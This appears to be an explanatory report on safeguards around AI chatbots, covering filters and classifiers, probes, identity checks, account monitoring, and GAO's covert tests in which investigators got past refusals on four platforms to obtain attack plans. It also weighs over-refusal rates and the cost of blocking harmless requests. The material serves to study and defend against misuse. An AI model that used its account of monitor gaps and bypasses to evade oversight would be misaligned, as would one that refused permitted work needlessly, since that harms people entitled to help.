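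These methods make a gap quicker to fix once someone has noticed it. When Wang and colleagues saw that many successful attacks relied on invented roles and scenarios, they added a guideline about these to the prompt, with no further training. For prompts refined by an attacking model, attack success fell from 58% to 4% in the 70B model trained to reason, but only from 94% to 84% in the refusal-trained one. The attacks disguised known harms and didn't test new ones, and the researchers didn't report how the guideline affected harmless requests. Still, a model that can apply a new written rule immediately can be updated for a newly discovered harm faster than one that needs thousands of new examples.

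## Filters, identity checks and monitoring around the model

A commercial chatbot can include safeguards outside the trained model. When a man asks how to get into his girlfriend's phone, a separate program may screen the question before it reaches the model and check the answer before he sees it. The company may also know who he is and what he asked last week. These safeguards can catch requests that the model should have refused, and some use information that isn't in the request.

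### A second check on each exchange

The filter is usually a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into safe and unsafe. Some classifiers read the user's request, and others read the model's answer. If a classifier blocks either one, the user gets a refusal even if the model itself would have answered.

Suppose a model answers 10 of every 100 harmful requests and a filter misses 5% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, an average of 0.5 harmful answers per 100 requests reach a user. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get the answer past the filter. If the filter misses half of those 10 answers, 5 reach a user. A second check therefore helps most when it fails on different requests than the model does.

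Over-refusals add up. If the model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests and the filter blocks 1% of the rest, users lose almost 3%.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers usually build such filters by collecting thousands of examples, labeling them safe or unsafe under a written policy, and training a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier is not given the policy itself, so it has to infer the rule from the examples, as a refusal-trained model does.

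### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers use training examples that are easier to produce, because a language model generates them from Anthropic's rules about which content is allowed and which isn't. The classifiers mainly target help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, so a case like a husband locking his wife out of her phone is well outside its scope.

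With the first version of the classifiers, Claude refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests and used 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic pointed out that the rise in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, wasn't statistically significant. If the increase is real, though, it would mean 3,800 extra refusals in a million conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the next version, Anthropic researchers say that the refusals and the extra computing limited where the company could use the system.

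The new version of the filter, an "exchange classifier", reads the request and the answer together because an answer such as "yes, twice that amount would be enough" is impossible to judge without the question. People who tried to break through it succeeded less than half as often as before, according to Anthropic, but it increased computing costs by 50%.

To reduce computation, the researchers use a lightweight classifier to screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flagged exchange gets a closer look instead of a refusal. The first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to a United Nations University summary of the system.

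If the exchange classifier adds 50% to compute when it reads every exchange, it should add roughly 2.75% when it reads only 5.5% of them, assuming those are of average length. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, which would bring the added compute down to about 1.25%. Screening alone can't explain a reduction that large, so the second stage must also use less compute than before.

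The first stage is a probe of the main model's activations. It adds almost no computation because the model has to compute those activations anyway. A probe can also detect a harmful answer partway through, when the signal of harm often returns but refusal training rarely makes the model stop. It doesn't need to decode encoded messages separately because it uses the model's internal representation of them, though hiding a request in computer code can still weaken the signal.

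In the finished system, the probe gets 55% of the weight in the final decision and the second classifier 45%. UNU reports that a probe and a small classifier together did better than a larger classifier alone, as one would expect if the two make different mistakes.

The researchers tested the system with more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks. No single attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence against a universal jailbreak, one method that works on everything, but weaker evidence about an attacker who wants the answer to only one question. An attack that worked on seven of the eight questions would still count as a failure.

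The system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests in a million. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so the share of harmless requests it blocks may be even lower. But a low average can still mean that a few people are refused often. If one request in 1,000 were about biological research and all the refusals fell on those requests, the system would block half of them. Something like this may explain why Claude models did so badly on the benign biology prompts in *RefusalBench*.

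### Classifiers that read the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released as a preview in October 2025, takes a policy and some text, reasons about whether the text violates the policy, and gives a verdict. Anyone can download it and supply their own policy. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find fake reviews.

The model is based on Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained the tool to label content according to a given policy, rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts. OpenAI wanted it to learn how to apply policies in general, including ones it had never seen.

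This makes it much quicker to cover a new harm. Suppose a company learns that husbands are using its chatbot to lock their wives out of their phones. With an ordinary classifier, the company has to collect or generate examples of such requests and similar harmless ones, then retrain the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, someone adds a sentence to the policy, and the filter can apply it to the next message. OpenAI recommends the approach for harms that are new or changing, or that have too few examples to train on.

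Someone still has to write that sentence. Until then, the filter compares the husband's question with a policy about intruders and may not flag it. A company could instead write a very broad rule against helping anyone to harm another person, but then the filter has to detect the harm on its own, which is the same problem the chatbot had. Broad rules also tend to increase over-refusal.

Reading a policy is also slow and expensive. In some launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning. To save money, it uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reads in subjects such as biology and self-harm. This partly undoes the advantage. If the small classifiers look only for biology and self-harm, the husband's question never reaches Safety Reasoner, which could apply the new rule, and the company has to change the classifiers too.

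The accuracy results are mixed. In OpenAI's main test, the filter received several policies at once, and a verdict counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. This is demanding because a filter that was right 95% of the time on each of ten policies would be right on all ten only about 60% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard did better on this test than GPT-5 Thinking, a much more general model, but slightly worse on ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot requests. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than one that reasons from the policy.

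A company can therefore use a policy-reading filter while a harm is new, and train a dedicated classifier once it has enough examples. Similarly, OpenAI often launches a product with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in real use.

### Who is asking

A filter can't distinguish a bereaved son from a thief if both send the same words. Checking identity or employment can help, because a company can justify giving a full answer to someone with a credential that few malicious users hold.

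Once Anthropic has exempted a biologist from its biological filter, she can ask her question bluntly, without having to justify it to get past the filter.

Identity verification can't establish what a user will do with the answer. Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 includes five cases involving biological research. In one, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, a researcher asked Claude to help draft a grant proposal for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The proposal involved making the virus more transmissible and more dangerous. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also produce a more harmful virus. Confirming that the person was a virologist would have revealed little about their intentions, because virologists write grant proposals about viruses as part of their job.

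Anthropic's suspicions rested largely on who the users seemed to be. Common Dreams reports that in all five cases, the company suspected the researchers of having ties to a government or military in a country it had banned, of deliberately hiding their location and identity, or both. Hiding a location can be suspicious, but a scientist in a banned country has to do it to use Claude even for a harmless purpose.

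A credential can also end up with the wrong person if an employee lends an account to a colleague or a thief steals it. A researcher may also change projects after the company has checked them. Verified accounts with more access are more attractive to thieves. A company can limit the damage by granting access for particular subjects and repeating its checks from time to time.

Verification reduces over-refusal mainly for people with institutions behind them, because the restrictions stay in place for everyone who can't pass the check. A hospital or a large security firm can easily prove what it does. A student, a retired scientist or a hobbyist who looks for security flaws may have no employer to vouch for them, although most such people are harmless too.

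Identity checks also don't remove the need to anticipate harms, because a company has to decide which subjects require a credential before it can ask anyone for one. It would be unlikely to include locking a spouse out of a phone, and even if it did, being a verified biologist would be irrelevant to that request.

### Looking back over an account

Monitoring uses what a person has done over time. A company can run classifiers over past conversations, have staff review flagged accounts, and then warn a user, close an account or tell the police. This may catch a harmful task that someone has split into harmless requests. For example, reviewers can connect a question about a school map on Tuesday with one about knives on Friday, even if each looked ordinary when it arrived.

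Monitoring can also reveal harms that nobody listed. A reviewer who reads the husband's conversations might see what he is doing and report the gap in the policy. But no company can have people read everything, so reviewers usually see what classifiers flag, and classifiers are built to detect harms the company already knows about. Complaints, news reports and random samples of conversations are better ways to find the others. Even then, the company learns about the harm from someone the harm has already affected.

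Over eight months, Anthropic banned several accounts that had used Claude for research into highly contagious diseases, according to its September report. The broadcaster WDBO says the only case in the report that involved Anthropic's newer and more powerful models was a campaign to copy a model's abilities. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions another disclosure from September, about users in Yemen who tried and failed to build missiles with an AI model. Reports like these include only the misuse that a company detected, so they can't show how much it missed.

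Monitoring often comes too late to prevent the answer. OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner in the background in some products so that users don't have to wait, and steps in if it finds something unsafe. That may be soon enough for a project that takes months, such as modifying a virus, but it is little use when the person needs only one answer.

Another drawback is that the company has to keep people's conversations and sometimes read them. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed worried about this. People with this worry may stop telling the chatbot anything important, including information it needs to give safe advice.

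Mistakes are also more serious here than in a chat window. A user who is wrongly refused loses one answer, but one who is wrongly banned loses their account, and one who is wrongly reported could have the police at their door. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and its monitoring flags 90% of those and one in 10,000 of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than one in 100 of the flagged accounts belongs to an attacker. Human reviewers can clear most of the harmless users, but only by reading what they wrote.

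OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of those people were dangerous, but it suggests that the company refers far fewer users than a purely automatic system would flag.

All these safeguards depend on a company running the model. Someone who downloads an open model can leave out the filter, and nobody checks their identity or reviews their history. Refusal training is then the only safeguard left, and they may be able to remove that too, as Arditi and colleagues showed by removing the refusal direction.

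### The government's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, posed as attackers to test Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used platforms at the time. The companies didn't know about the tests, which GAO describes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released to the public in November. Because the platforms were ordinary commercial services, the tests covered whatever filters and monitoring the companies had in place as well as the models' training.

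After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and replaced their names with letters in the results.

The investigators' prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms. GAO lists refusals, removed information and suspended accounts among the responses. Systems outside the model normally remove information and suspend accounts, so some of those systems apparently detected the danger too. The investigators got past the safeguards each time with common bypass techniques. In less than 12 hours, each platform produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. All four suggested specific targets, and three suggested when to attack.

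Investigators checked the plans by doing research, visiting the sites and interviewing experts, including a bomb squad commander. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets. GAO considered the plans feasible despite their mistakes.

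A count of refusals can be misleading. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO discussed more than 300 test prompts with one company. According to Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, the company said that a third of the prompts got benign answers, a third were refused, and a third got replies that steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh said the investigators still "got the nefarious information that we were after."

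None of those three groups covers harmful answers. Unless the thirds were only approximate, the company must have counted the replies that supplied the plan as benign or as redirections. Each reply may have looked acceptable alone and become dangerous only in combination, or the company's classifier may have mislabeled some replies. In either case, the investigators got the plan even though two-thirds of the prompts received no direct answer.

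Every developer has anticipated requests about bombs, and the safeguards recognised the subject in all four tests, but they couldn't keep refusing a persistent person who changed his approach. This counts against the idea that safeguards fail mainly because nobody anticipated the harm. Anthropic's reply to GAO is consistent with this, since the company doesn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, which is the weakness of relying on stated context.

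Anthropic also said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can be defeated. It disputed GAO's comparison between models and said it couldn't verify the findings. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it tries to improve safety with each release. All four said their products had improved since the spring.

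Four tests can show that something is possible, but they are too few to estimate how often it happens. GAO tested each platform once. If a similar tester had only a 47% chance of success on each platform, four successes out of four would still occur about 5% of the time. The results also can't show which company's safeguards are best. GAO didn't name the platforms, and even if it had, one scenario per platform isn't enough to separate the effect of the platform from the effect of the task.

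The 12-hour figure also depends on the tester. GAO says the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience. Its investigators could also consult experts when checking the results. A less capable attacker might take longer or miss a mistake such as the misplaced roads.

GAO says that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. That speed matters, particularly for someone who would otherwise have given up. It also leaves very little time for monitoring, since a team that reviewed flagged accounts the next morning would have found the plan already finished. To measure how much danger the platforms added, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators to work on the same scenarios with only a search engine.
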